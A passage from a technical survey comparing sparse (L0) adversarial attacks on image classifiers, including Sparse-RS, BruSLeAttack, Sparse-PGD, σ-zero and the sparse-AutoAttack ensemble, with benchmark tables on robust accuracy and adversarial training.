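The original experiments measured robust error (100% minus robust accuracy). On ImageNet, they attacked two normally trained networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 500 images and changing at most 50 pixels in each, about 0.1% of the image. On CIFAR-10, they attacked one model trained for L2 robustness and one for L1 robustness, changing at most 24 pixels. Sparse-RS was limited to 10,000 queries per image. The main white-box attack used for comparison was PGD0, a version of PGD that projects its result onto the L0 ball.

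| Attack | Access | VGG, 50 pixels | ResNet, 50 pixels | L2-trained, 24 pixels | L1-trained, 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | white-box | 87.0% | 81.2% | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| PGD0 with estimated gradients | black-box | 61.4% | 51.8% | – | – |
| CornerSearch | black-box | 82.0% | 72.0% | 59.3% | 64.9% |
| Sparse-RS | black-box | 98.2% | 95.8% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

CornerSearch had a budget of about 600,000 queries per image on ImageNet, 60 times as many as Sparse-RS, and still found fewer errors. It requires so much computation that the test covered only 100 images. The budgets of PGD0 and Sparse-RS are harder to compare, because PGD0 ran for 2,000 gradient steps on ImageNet while Sparse-RS made up to 10,000 forward passes.

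The black-box attack probably beat the white-box L0 attacks on the two ImageNet networks because the white-box attacks of the time were weak. Such a result often points to masked gradients, but these networks had no defence.

The gap narrows when the limit is on the number of features changed. With 50 features on ImageNet, Sparse-RS reached 92.8% on VGG and 88.8% on ResNet, while PDPGD, the strongest white-box attack in that test, reached 89.6% and 87.2%. With 24 features on CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS reached 63.4% on the L2-trained model, compared with 52.9% for FMN, the best white-box attack in that test. On the L1-trained model, FMN reached 28.2%, about ten points below Sparse-RS.

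The L1-trained model does better because changing 24 features stays near its training limit. That limit is an L1 size of 12, which is enough to push about 24 entries to 0 or 1. Changing 24 pixels in all three channels gives an L1 size of about 36.

When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class and could change 150 features, the gradient attack PDPGD did better than Sparse-RS. With 100,000 queries, Sparse-RS succeeded on 80.0% of images on ResNet and 90.8% on VGG, compared with 94.2% and 92.8% for PDPGD. When the limit was 150 pixels instead, Sparse-RS did much better than PGD0, succeeding on 95.6% of images against 67.8% on ResNet, and 98.2% against 62.8% on VGG. Its lead over white-box attacks in 2022 therefore depended on the attacker's goal and on whether the limit counted features or pixels.

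### The ABS models

The clearest case of an overestimated defence is ABS and Binary ABS, two classifiers of handwritten digits that Schott and colleagues proposed in 2019. Unlike ordinary classifiers, they label an image by searching for the inputs to a generative model that best reproduce it, using 50 steps of gradient descent and 1,000 repetitions for each prediction. Calculating a gradient through the whole search takes too much compute, even for someone who has the model's code and weights.

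Schott and colleagues therefore used only black-box attacks to test L0 robustness. Their Pointwise Attack, limited to 12 pixels and restarted ten times, gave a robust error of 31% on ABS and 23% on Binary ABS. Croce and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images with two other attacks. CornerSearch, with 50,000 queries, gave 29% and 28%. Sparse-RS, with five runs of 10,000 queries, gave 55% and 51%.

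Measured robust accuracy thus fell from 69% to 45% on ABS, and from 77% under the Pointwise Attack to 49% on Binary ABS. With 100 images, each figure has a standard error of about five points, too small to account for these drops. The Pointwise Attack was at a disadvantage because it uses only labels, but CornerSearch also uses scores and had the same total number of queries, so most of the difference must come from the search itself. These results also show that a black-box attack can be the practical choice for an evaluator with full access to a model.

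### Fewer queries and other values of α

The query limit matters more to Sparse-RS on some targets than on others. On the undefended VGG network, with a limit of 50 pixels, it fooled the model on 97.6% of the correctly classified images, using a mean of 737 queries and a median of 88. On ResNet it succeeded on 94.6%, with a mean of 1,176 and a median of 150. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of hard images took most of the queries. Stopping the ResNet run after 150 queries would have left about half the images correctly classified, instead of 5.4%. A run planned for 150 queries might do somewhat better, because the schedule would move to small exchanges sooner.

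Targeted attacks need far more queries than untargeted ones. With 150 pixels on ResNet, the median was 6,960 queries, and the success rate was about 80% after 20,000 queries and 95.6% after 100,000. Zhong and Liu object that CornerSearch and Sparse-RS usually need thousands of queries to find an adversarial example, which makes them hard to scale to large datasets. The medians for untargeted attacks on undefended networks are well below that, but people run robustness tests mainly on defended models, where a short run can miss many vulnerable images.

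The initial value of α affects how many queries the attack needs more than how often it succeeds. Croce and colleagues tried nine values of α_init between 0.01 and 1 on VGG. With 10,000 queries, the success rate stayed close to 100% for all nine and dipped slightly at the largest. Values between 0.1 and 0.4 needed the fewest queries.

The decay of α matters more. With α held constant, small values still succeeded but took more queries, while the largest values had clearly lower success rates. Results varied little across ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points on VGG and 0.7 on ResNet at 50 pixels.

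Those tests used undefended networks and a generous query limit, so they do not show that one value works everywhere. Croce and colleagues used 0.3 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, 0.1 for targeted ones, 0.1 for features on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 for malware. An evaluator with few queries or a robust model has reason to try several values.

### SparseEvo

Later attacks also search over sets of pixels but propose the next set differently. SparseEvo (Vo et al., 2022), like the Pointwise Attack, uses only the classifier's labels. It starts with a second image that already produces the desired error, and represents each candidate as a string of bits, where 1 means that a pixel takes its colour from the second image and 0 means that it keeps its original colour.

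The attack keeps a population of such strings. At each step it mixes two of them at random and switches off every 1 in the best string where the mixture has a 0. It then switches off a random share of the remaining 1s. The result replaces the worst string in the population if it still causes the desired error and is closer to the original.

On ImageNet, Vo and colleagues found that SparseEvo with 1,000 queries beat the Pointwise Attack with 5,000 in untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success. With 5,000 queries, SparseEvo matched white-box PGD0. These comparisons do not show that SparseEvo is better than Sparse-RS, which receives scores as well as labels and had beaten PGD0.

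In the experiments with targeted attacks, ResNet-50 appeared much more robust at 10,000 queries than a vision transformer, a network built on attention instead of convolution. At 20,000 queries, the two were almost equally robust. A ranking of models under a small query limit may therefore reflect how quickly the attack progresses on each model more than how robust it is.

### BruSLeAttack, the equal-budget rival

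Two years later, *BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) proposed a similar score-based attack and compared it directly with Sparse-RS. Unlike Sparse-RS, the attack uses failed attempts to guide later ones. It first assigns each pixel one fixed, randomly drawn corner colour. It then searches only for the set of pixels to replace, so each pixel has one possible new colour instead of eight.

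Sparse-RS chooses pixels uniformly at random, whereas BruSLeAttack records how the loss changed when it exchanged each pixel. If removing a pixel tends to raise the loss, that pixel probably matters, so the attack becomes more likely to keep it. The attack turns these records into the chance of choosing each pixel using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. When adding pixels, it also favours those whose new colour differs most from the original. As in Sparse-RS, it exchanges fewer pixels at a time as the search proceeds and accepts a new set only if the loss falls.

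Vo and colleagues gave both attacks 5,000 queries on ImageNet and tested ResNet-50 models with and without defences. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The random noise defence is designed to disrupt black-box attacks.

| Model | Sparse-RS, 20 pixels | BruSLeAttack, 20 pixels | Sparse-RS, 100 pixels | BruSLeAttack, 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.6% | 24.0% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
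| L-infinity-trained | 43.8% | 42.2% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| L2-trained | 89.8% | 88.4% | 68.4% | 66.4% |
| Random noise defence | 90.8% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 42.6% |

In a comparison by its own designers, BruSLeAttack was stronger than Sparse-RS under an equal budget on all four models and at all five pixel limits tested. On the two adversarially trained models, the gain was between 0.4 and 2.4 points, or two to 12 images out of 500, so replacing Sparse-RS would probably change the measured robustness of such models only slightly. The gain was much larger on the random noise defence, at 6 to 14 points, perhaps because a record built up over many queries is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

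*GreedyPixel* (2025) uses BruSLeAttack as the baseline for sparse attacks, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still describes it as the state of the art among score-based sparse attacks. The attack in *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) builds its perturbations from rectangular marks and competes with patch attacks, so its results do not apply to attacks that can choose pixels freely.

Random logit scaling defends against score-based attacks, and it targets the step that Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack share. It multiplies all the scores by a random positive number, which changes the size of the margin, so a worse set of pixels can look better by chance. Someone testing their own model can avoid this by running the attack on the unscaled scores. Any adversarial example this finds also fools the defended model, because scaling does not change the predicted class.

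## How can gradients guide an attack that may change only a few pixels?

Random search tests one set of pixels per query and uses only the resulting change in the model's scores. An evaluator who has the model's weights can also compute the gradient for every input entry in one backward pass. But the gradient describes the effect of small changes to all entries, whereas an L0 limit allows large changes to a few.

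### Why PGD0 gets stuck

Croce and Hein introduced PGD0, the L0 version of PGD, in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. After each gradient step, its projection clips every pixel to the valid range and calculates a gain for each pixel i:

φ_i = Σ_j (y_ij − x_ij)² − Σ_j (y_ij − z_ij)²

Here x is the original image, y is the image after the gradient step, z is the clipped version of y, and j runs over the colour channels. PGD0 keeps the k pixels with the largest gains and restores the others to their original values. The result is the closest point to y that satisfies both the L0 limit and the pixel range.

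For example, take x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) again, where each entry is now a grey pixel, and a proposed change of (0.8, 0.6, 0.5). The gains are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.25. If the attacker may change one pixel, PGD0 keeps the change to the second, which clipping reduces to 0.5, so the perturbation is (0, 0.5, 0).

Suppose the gradient now favours the third pixel, and the next step changes it by 0.4 but leaves the second where it is. The gains are 0.25 for the second pixel and 0.16 for the third, so the projection keeps the second and resets the third to its original value. This can happen at every later step, because an unselected pixel always restarts from zero and must exceed a selected pixel's gain in a single step. A larger step size makes it easier for a new pixel to replace a selected one, but the gradient is accurate only for small changes, so a large step may select the wrong pixel.

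Zhong and Liu report that PGD0 is very likely to get trapped in local maxima. *SegPAR* (2026), which proposes a sparse attack on image segmentation, also attributes this to the non-convex L0 constraint.

### Separating the choice of pixels from their colours

Later attacks avoid this problem by keeping a candidate change for every pixel, even the pixels they currently leave unchanged. They write the perturbation as δ = p ⊙ m, where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The magnitude p holds the candidate changes, and the binary mask m is 1 for the pixels being changed and 0 for the rest.

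Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) argued in *AutoAdversary* for choosing the pixels and their changes together. Most earlier sparse attacks alternated between ranking pixels with a hand-crafted rule and attacking the selected ones. AutoAdversary instead trains a neural network during the attack to produce a mask with values between 0 and 1, and gradually sharpens these values until they are practically 0 or 1. Starting with too sharp a mask would fix the selection before the search begins, which amounts to choosing pixels at random.

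SAIF, another attack from 2022, also splits the perturbation into a magnitude and a mask and updates both with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Zhong and Liu found that it gets trapped too and performs poorly on adversarially trained models.

### Sparse-PGD step by step

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, uses SAIF's split but updates both parts differently. It gives each pixel a continuous score that stands in for its mask value.

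1. **Start.** The attack draws random magnitudes p and a random score for each pixel.
2. **Build the mask.** A sigmoid function maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. The attack sets the k highest values to 1 and the rest to 0, multiplies this mask by p and adds the result to the image. It then computes the loss and its gradient with respect to δ.
3. **Update the magnitudes.** Each entry of p has its own limits, as under an L-infinity constraint. The attack therefore moves the entries by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips them to the pixel range.
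4. **Update the scores.** For each pixel, the attack multiplies the gradient by p and by the slope of the sigmoid, summing over the colour channels. It scales these values to a total L2 length of 1, multiplies them by a step size and adds them to the scores. This calculation skips the top-k selection, which is not always differentiable.
5. **Repeat or restart.** The attack returns to step 2 until the model makes an error or the iterations run out. If the mask has not changed for three consecutive iterations, the attack replaces all the scores with new random ones.

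The restart is necessary because the mask depends only on the order of the scores. Small changes in the scores usually leave that order unchanged, so Sparse-PGD can get stuck too.

A single step on a three-pixel grey image shows how a swap happens. Suppose the image is x = (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) and the attack may change only one pixel (k = 1). The scores are (0.5, 0.4, −1.0) and the magnitudes are (0.6, −0.5, 0.3). The first pixel has the highest score, so the perturbation is (0.6, 0, 0).

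If the gradient is (0.2, −1.0, 0.1), step 4 gives 0.028, 0.120 and 0.006 before scaling. With the published step size of 0.25 times the square root of the number of pixels, the new scores are about 0.60, 0.82 and −0.98. The second pixel now replaces the first. Its candidate change of −0.5 is already stored in p, whereas PGD0 would have to build it from zero in one step.

### The sparse and the unprojected gradient

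Sparse-PGD has two versions, which differ only in how they update p. The sparse-gradient version multiplies the gradient by the binary mask, so only the selected pixels' magnitudes change. The unprojected-gradient version multiplies it by the sigmoid values instead. Because these values are all positive and the update uses only the sign of the result, every entry of p with a nonzero gradient moves by a full step.

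In the example above, with a step of 0.25, the sparse gradient changes p to (0.85, −0.5, 0.3). The unprojected gradient changes it to (0.85, −0.75, 0.55), so the second pixel enters with a larger change.

According to Zhong and Liu, the sparse gradient is better at refining the current choice of pixels (exploitation) because it matches the perturbation that the model received. The unprojected gradient is better at exploration because it also develops changes for pixels that the attack may select later. They recommend running both versions.

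Zhong and Liu tested the components of the sparse-gradient version on Jiang and colleagues' L1-trained CIFAR-10 model, with a limit of 20 pixels. PGD0 without restarts reduced robust accuracy to 49.4%. Splitting the perturbation into p and the mask m, without the continuous scores, made the attack weaker, with robust accuracy at 58.0%. Adding the scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding random reinitialisation lowered it further to 18.1%. The split is therefore useful only with a good way to update the mask.

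The settings mattered much less. Raising or lowering either step size by a factor of up to four kept robust accuracy between 18.1% and 21.0%, and waiting one to ten iterations before a restart kept it between 18.1% and 18.5%.

Sparse-PGD is still used as a standard L0 attack. For example, *USAD* (2026) uses it with limits of 10 to 100 pixels to test a detector of adversarial examples.

### σ-zero's smooth count

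Unlike Sparse-PGD, minimum-norm attacks do not need a fixed k. FMN and PDPGD, two such attacks from 2021, use gradients but do not target L0 specifically. FMN takes fast gradient steps that work for several norms. PDPGD replaces the L0 count with a smoother measure that does not set the smallest changes to exactly zero.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, proposed a minimum-norm attack made specifically for L0. It replaces the number of changed entries with a smooth count that has a usable gradient:

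Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

An entry that has not changed contributes 0, and an entry whose change is large compared with √σ contributes almost 1. For the perturbation (0.5, 0.02, 0), the true count is 2. The smooth count depends on σ:

| σ | Contribution of 0.5 | Contribution of 0.02 | Contribution of 0 | Smooth count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.714 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.001 (default) | 0.996 | 0.286 | 0 | 1.28 |
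| 0.000001 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0 | 2.00 |

A smaller σ gives a more accurate count but leaves almost no slope for gradient descent to follow, except very close to zero. At the default value, the slope is 20.4 for the change of 0.02 and 0.016 for the change of 0.5. Gradient descent therefore pushes the small change towards zero and barely affects the large one.

### The loss and the adaptive threshold

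σ-zero minimises the sum of two terms. One is the smooth count divided by the number of entries d, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The other is a loss that depends on the model's scores:

L = max(z_y − max z_k, 0) + 1 if the model is still correct, with the inner maximum over all k ≠ y

L = 0 once the model makes an error

While the model is correct, steps based on the gradient of L lower the margin. The smooth count has little influence on these steps because σ-zero divides it by d, which is 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Once the model makes an error, L and its gradient are zero, so only the smooth count affects the next step and the perturbation shrinks. If this makes the model correct again, L resumes lowering the margin. The extra 1 does not affect the gradient, but it ensures that an image the model gets right never has a lower total than one it gets wrong.

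The attack starts from the original image and repeats these steps, by default 1,000 times:

1. It computes the gradient of the sum and scales it so that its largest entry has size 1.
2. It moves δ against this gradient and clips the image to the valid range. The step size starts at 1 and decreases over the run.
3. It sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to exactly zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
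4. If the model now makes an error, the attack raises τ by 0.01 times the step size, which removes more changes in the next iteration. Otherwise it lowers τ by the same amount.
5. It saves the perturbation if it causes an error with fewer changes than any before.

Suppose, late in a run, the perturbation (0.5, 0.02, 0) fools the model, the step size is 0.01 and τ is 0.015. After scaling, the gradient is about 0.0008 for the first entry and 1 for the second. The step leaves the first change at almost exactly 0.5 and reduces the second to 0.01. The threshold then removes the second change, leaving only the first. If this sparser perturbation still fools the model, the attack saves it and raises τ to 0.0151.

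The attack needs the threshold because the smooth count alone does not make perturbations sparse. Without the threshold, the attack changed a median of 3,070 of the 3,072 entries on one CIFAR-10 model, compared with 32 for the complete attack. Adapting the threshold mattered less. With τ fixed at its starting value, the median was still 32, and the share of images broken with at most 50 changes fell only from 73.0% to 71.7%. Removing the scaling in step 1 reduced that share to 39.8%.

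### How σ-zero compares with other minimum-norm attacks

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on 18 models: two for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ten for CIFAR-10 and six for ImageNet. The table gives the median number of features each attack had to change on five of these models. Every attack had 1,000 iterations. The ImageNet comparison did not include PDPGD.

| Model | PDPGD | FMN | B&B | σ-zero |
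|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained | 63 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | 55 | 33 | 17 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L1-trained (Croce and Hein) | 75 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet, undefended | – | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained transformer | – | 58 | 31 | 23 |

Images that the model misclassifies without an attack enter the medians as needing zero changes. They also count as successes, so the success rates in these experiments equal 100% minus robust accuracy.

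B&B came close to σ-zero on several models but was much slower. On the ImageNet transformer, B&B took 178 seconds per image and σ-zero took 5.7. FMN was about as fast as σ-zero but needed considerably more changes. It was also less reliable in short runs. With 100 iterations on Croce and Hein's L1-trained model, FMN found an adversarial example of any size for only 43.9% of the images, while σ-zero found one for all of them.

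### Unequal query budgets

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with three fixed-budget attacks: PGD0, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. They gave the gradient attacks 1,000 iterations, each with a forward and a backward pass through the model, and gave Sparse-RS 2,000 queries because it needs only forward passes. To match the fixed-budget attacks, they stopped σ-zero as soon as it found an adversarial example within the perturbation limit.

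They reported that σ-zero did best on 17 of the 18 models, but in their detailed results, with a limit of 24 features, another attack was ahead on five of the 12 MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, each time by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, with a limit of 100 features, σ-zero led on all six models by 4.3 to 12.5 points.

Although the number of passes was equal, 2,000 queries is a small budget for Sparse-RS. Croce and colleagues used 10,000 in their main untargeted experiments, and Zhong and Liu found that the attack was still improving at 10,000. Cinà and colleagues ran a second comparison with five times the original budgets. The table shows success rates in percent for six CIFAR-10 models at 24 features, with the smaller budget before the arrow and the larger after. Sparse-PGD is represented by the better of its two versions.

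| Model | Sparse-PGD, 1,000 → 5,000 iterations | Sparse-RS, 2,000 → 10,000 queries | σ-zero, 1,000 → 5,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity-trained, Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 66.4 → 71.9 | 72.5 → 82.9 | 77.1 → 80.9 |
| L-infinity-trained, Addepalli and colleagues (2022) | 65.1 → 68.6 | 64.8 → 76.6 | 74.0 → 77.7 |
| L2-trained, Augustin and colleagues (2020) | 64.8 → 68.6 | 59.2 → 71.2 | 75.1 → 78.1 |
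| L2-trained, Engstrom and colleagues (2019) | 81.6 → 84.2 | 63.8 → 77.1 | 81.4 → 84.0 |
| L1-trained, Croce and Hein (2021) | 36.2 → 37.3 | 30.9 → 38.4 | 38.7 → 41.0 |
| L1-trained, Jiang and colleagues (2023) | 55.9 → 57.3 | 49.4 → 54.9 | 55.7 → 57.1 |

The larger budget helped Sparse-RS most, raising its success rates by 5.5 to 13.3 points, compared with 1.4 to 3.8 for σ-zero. Sparse-RS overtook σ-zero on the model by Carmon and colleagues, and σ-zero's lead on the model by Addepalli and colleagues shrank from 9.2 points to 1.1. Much of σ-zero's lead over Sparse-RS at this limit was therefore due to the short runs.

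Even these results may understate how well Sparse-RS performs, because Cinà and colleagues used its default settings. Zhong and Liu used a larger initial exchange, α_init = 0.8, and found that their tuned version outperformed the original.

At larger limits, Sparse-RS still trailed the gradient-based attacks even with extra queries. With 100 features on Croce and Hein's model, Sparse-RS reached 79.6% after 10,000 queries, compared with 99.0% for σ-zero and 98.5% for Sparse-PGD after 5,000 iterations. On the ImageNet transformer, also with 100 features, five times as many queries raised Sparse-RS only from 45.9% to 48.8%, while σ-zero reached 78.8% with the smaller budget.

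Zhong and Liu found a similar pattern when they varied the pixel limit on models trained for different norms. Sparse-RS did slightly better than Sparse-PGD only on an L-infinity-trained model at small limits, and Sparse-PGD overtook it as the limit grew. They attribute this to the search space being smaller when the attack may change only a few pixels.

They also defined an equal budget differently, giving both attacks 10,000 iterations. Sparse-PGD therefore made about twice as many passes through the model for an image that withstood the whole run. Yet on 1,000 images and one robust model, it took 42 or 45 minutes, depending on the version, while Sparse-RS took 59. The comparison can therefore favour a different attack depending on whether iterations, passes or running time are held equal.

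### Features and pixels in the direct comparison

The limit on changes also differs between the two gradient attacks. In σ-zero it applies to features, while Sparse-PGD's original mask has one value per pixel, which would have let Sparse-PGD change up to three times as many features under the same limit.

Cinà and colleagues say they ran the fixed-budget attacks with limits on features, but they do not explain how they adapted Sparse-PGD's mask. The simplest way to adapt it is to give each colour channel its own mask value. Li and colleagues describe a similar change for AutoAdversary, whose mask can apply to pixels or channels depending on the shape of the network's output.

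The results suggest that Cinà and colleagues' Sparse-PGD runs did count features rather than pixels. In Zhong and Liu's test on Jiang and colleagues' model, Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient broke 81.9% of the images with a limit of 20 pixels. In Cinà and colleagues' test on what appears to be the same model, that version broke only 53.4% with a limit of 24 after 5,000 iterations. Zhong and Liu's run was twice as long, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, whereas a limit on features would.

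The comparison was therefore probably fair in the number of entries each attack could change, but it tested Sparse-PGD under a limit its designers had not tuned it for. Their step size for the scores depends on the number of pixels, and a different step size might work better for a mask with three values per pixel.

σ-zero's results do not transfer directly to pixel limits either. A perturbation that changes 24 features affects at most 24 pixels, so σ-zero's success rate at 24 features is a lower bound on what is possible with 24 pixels. But σ-zero treats changing three channels of one pixel as three changes, so it has no reason to use the two extra channels that a pixel limit would allow for free.

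A smooth count can also count pixels. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) adds up the squared changes within each group of entries before applying a similar smooth function. A group can be a single channel, a whole pixel or several neighbouring pixels. If σ-zero's formula used this grouping, the perturbation (0.5, 0.02, 0), treated as the three channels of one pixel, would have a count of 0.2504 / 0.2514 = 0.996 instead of 1.28. Cinà and colleagues did not test such a version, so their experiments do not show whether σ-zero or Sparse-PGD is stronger under a pixel limit.

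## What does an L0 ensemble find that its single attacks miss?

No single attack has been strongest in every comparison under an L0 limit. Zhong and Liu therefore combined random search with gradient attacks in sparse-AutoAttack, which they tested on 15 CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 20 pixels. The ensemble broke few images that its best member missed, lowering robust accuracy by at most 1.8 points. But the best member changed from model to model, and relying on the wrong one could give a robust accuracy almost 40 points higher than the ensemble's.

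### How sparse-AutoAttack runs

The ensemble runs three attacks in sequence: Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient, and Sparse-RS. Each is allowed 10,000 iterations per image and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. Later attacks skip images that an earlier one has broken, so the order affects the running time but, apart from random variation, not the final robust accuracy.

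Sparse-AutoAttack runs 20,000 gradient iterations and 10,000 random-search queries on an image that withstands all its attacks. On such an image, AutoAttack's two APGD attacks run a total of 1,000 iterations. Sparse-AutoAttack therefore needs considerably more computation in the worst case, although Zhong and Liu describe the two ensembles as similar in computational complexity.

### What carried over from AutoAttack

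| Part of AutoAttack | In sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Different attacks in sequence, with fixed settings | Kept |
| Cross-entropy loss | Kept |
| DLR loss | Dropped, no improvement |
| Momentum and adaptive step size in APGD | Dropped, no improvement |
| Targeted runs | Dropped, weaker than one longer untargeted run |
| FAB | No minimum-norm attack in its place |
| Square Attack | Replaced by Sparse-RS, which also uses random search |

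Zhong and Liu report that Sparse-PGD did not get stronger with momentum (carrying part of the previous step into the next), adaptive step sizes or the DLR loss. They also found that a single long untargeted run beat several shorter runs aimed at particular classes when the total number of backward passes was the same.

They give no figures for these comparisons, but Sparse-PGD's low sensitivity to its step sizes leaves little for an adaptive rule to improve.

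The result for the DLR loss is less likely to hold for every model. Croce and Hein introduced DLR for classifiers so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. All three members of sparse-AutoAttack use cross-entropy, including Sparse-RS, which originally compared margins. Multiplying a classifier's scores by a large constant could therefore weaken the whole ensemble. Sparse-PGD would have no gradient to follow, and Sparse-RS would compute a loss of zero for most candidates and could not rank them. An evaluator can guard against this by running Sparse-RS on the margin.

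### Four models trained on sparse attacks

Adversarial training runs an attack at every training step, so the attack has to work in few iterations. Sparse-RS is too slow for this. When Zhong and Liu trained models with 20-iteration Sparse-RS, the models had almost no robustness.

They trained two models with PGD0 and two with Sparse-PGD. One model of each pair uses ordinary adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the adversarial examples. The other uses TRADES, which minimises the sum of two terms:

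CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image x with label y. The second, weighted by β, measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ between x and the adversarial image x′. The Sparse-PGD versions are called sAT and sTRADES.

Both run Sparse-PGD for 20 iterations and pick one of its two gradients at random for each batch of images. For sTRADES, this gave 61.7% robust accuracy under the ensemble, compared with 41.5% using the sparse gradient alone and 39.4% using the unprojected gradient alone. Training with a higher pixel limit than the one used in testing also helped. Robust accuracy was 34.0% when both limits were 20 pixels, 61.7% when the training limit was raised to 120, and 55.5% when it was raised to 200.

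### Results at 20 pixels

The table gives robust accuracy in percent on the full CIFAR-10 test set for 11 of the 15 models. PORT and DM are training methods that add generated images to the training set, and FDA uses strong data augmentation.

| Model | Clean | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
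| L-infinity-trained, PORT | 84.6 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| L-infinity-trained, DM | 92.4 | 26.9 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| L2-trained, PORT | 89.8 | 17.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| L2-trained, FDA | 91.8 | 25.5 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| L1-trained, APGD | 80.7 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| L1-trained, Fast-EG-L1 | 76.2 | 37.1 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 24.6 | 16.8 |
| PGD0-trained, ordinary | 77.5 | 56.0 | 9.9 | 21.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
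| PGD0-trained, TRADES | 90.0 | 61.1 | 27.3 | 37.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| sAT | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The PGD0-trained models resist mainly the attack that generated their training examples. The ordinary version has 56.0% robust accuracy under PGD0 and 2.4% under the ensemble. Under the ensemble, both versions are less robust than every model trained for another norm, although they would have ranked above all of those models if tested with PGD0 alone.

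Across all 15 models, Sparse-RS alone overestimated robust accuracy by up to 8.1 points relative to the ensemble, and the gap was largest on the APGD-trained L1 model. On sAT, each version of Sparse-PGD alone overestimated it by about 39 points or more. The gradient attacks added almost nothing to what Sparse-RS found on sAT and sTRADES, the two most robust models, so the ensemble's figures for those models depend almost entirely on Sparse-RS.

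Running both versions of Sparse-PGD made a difference on other models. The version using the sparse gradient was 5 to 7 points stronger on all four L-infinity-trained models, while the version using the unprojected gradient was slightly stronger on three of the four L2-trained models.

The ensemble's advantage over its best member was larger when attacks were allowed to change fewer pixels. With a limit of 10 pixels, the advantage reached 4.0 percentage points on an L2-trained model, where the best single attack left 47.1% of the images correctly classified and the ensemble left 43.1%.

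### Robustness from training for other norms

Training for L-infinity gives little protection against attacks that change 20 pixels. The four L-infinity-trained models had 84.6% to 92.4% clean accuracy but only 5.3% to 6.7% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 4.9% to 14.1% for the four L2-trained models and about 17% for the two L1-trained models.

Zhong and Liu suggest that L1 training helps most because the L1 ball is the closest convex approximation to the L0 constraint and because L1 attacks tend to produce fairly sparse examples. The protection is still limited because a 20-pixel change can far exceed the usual L1 limit.

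The advantage of L1 training also depends on how many pixels the attack may change. At a limit of 10 pixels, the two L1-trained models had 45.9% and 43.2% robust accuracy, and the two best L2-trained models had 43.8% and 43.1%. The L1-trained models were clearly ahead only at larger limits.

### Is gradient masking the reason?

On sTRADES, random search reduced robust accuracy to 61.8%, while the better gradient attack reduced it only to 81.7%. CornerSearch, which also needs no gradients, reduced it to 69.9% on 1,000 images. Zhong and Liu explain this gap as gradient masking, which they attribute to the non-convex L0 constraint. Because each step must satisfy the constraint, the change to the image often differs greatly from the direction of the gradient.

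However, the constraint is the same for every model, so it cannot by itself explain why Sparse-PGD was about seven points stronger than Sparse-RS on the L1-trained models but about 39 points weaker on sAT. Some of the difference must come from how the models were trained.

One likely cause is that the models overfit to the attack used in training. Sparse-PGD generated the training examples for sAT and sTRADES, just as PGD0 did for the models that resist little besides PGD0. Overfitting cannot fully explain Sparse-RS's lead, because Sparse-RS also beat the better version of Sparse-PGD on the L-infinity-trained models, which had no sparse training, though by only 0.6 to 3.2 points.

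Cinà and colleagues show that a large gap does not necessarily mean the gradients are useless. They tested an MNIST model trained for L2 and L-infinity robustness, with a limit of 24 pixels. Sparse-RS broke 98.9% of the images, while the two versions of Sparse-PGD broke 67.9% and 62.3% in 1,000 iterations. But σ-zero, which also uses gradients, broke 98.1%, so the gradients contained enough information to find most of the adversarial examples that Sparse-PGD missed.

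The same test would be informative on sTRADES. If σ-zero, limited to 20 features, broke many of the images that Sparse-PGD missed with 20 pixels, this would suggest that Sparse-PGD missed them mainly because of its search. If σ-zero failed too, the result would be harder to interpret, because a limit of 20 features is stricter than a limit of 20 pixels.

Another test would separate the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. An evaluator could take the pixels from a successful Sparse-RS attack, give them random colours, and let a gradient attack adjust only those colours. If the gradient attack usually succeeded, the gradients would be reliable once the attack had the right pixels, but if it usually failed, they would be misleading even then.

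### Later training methods narrow the gap

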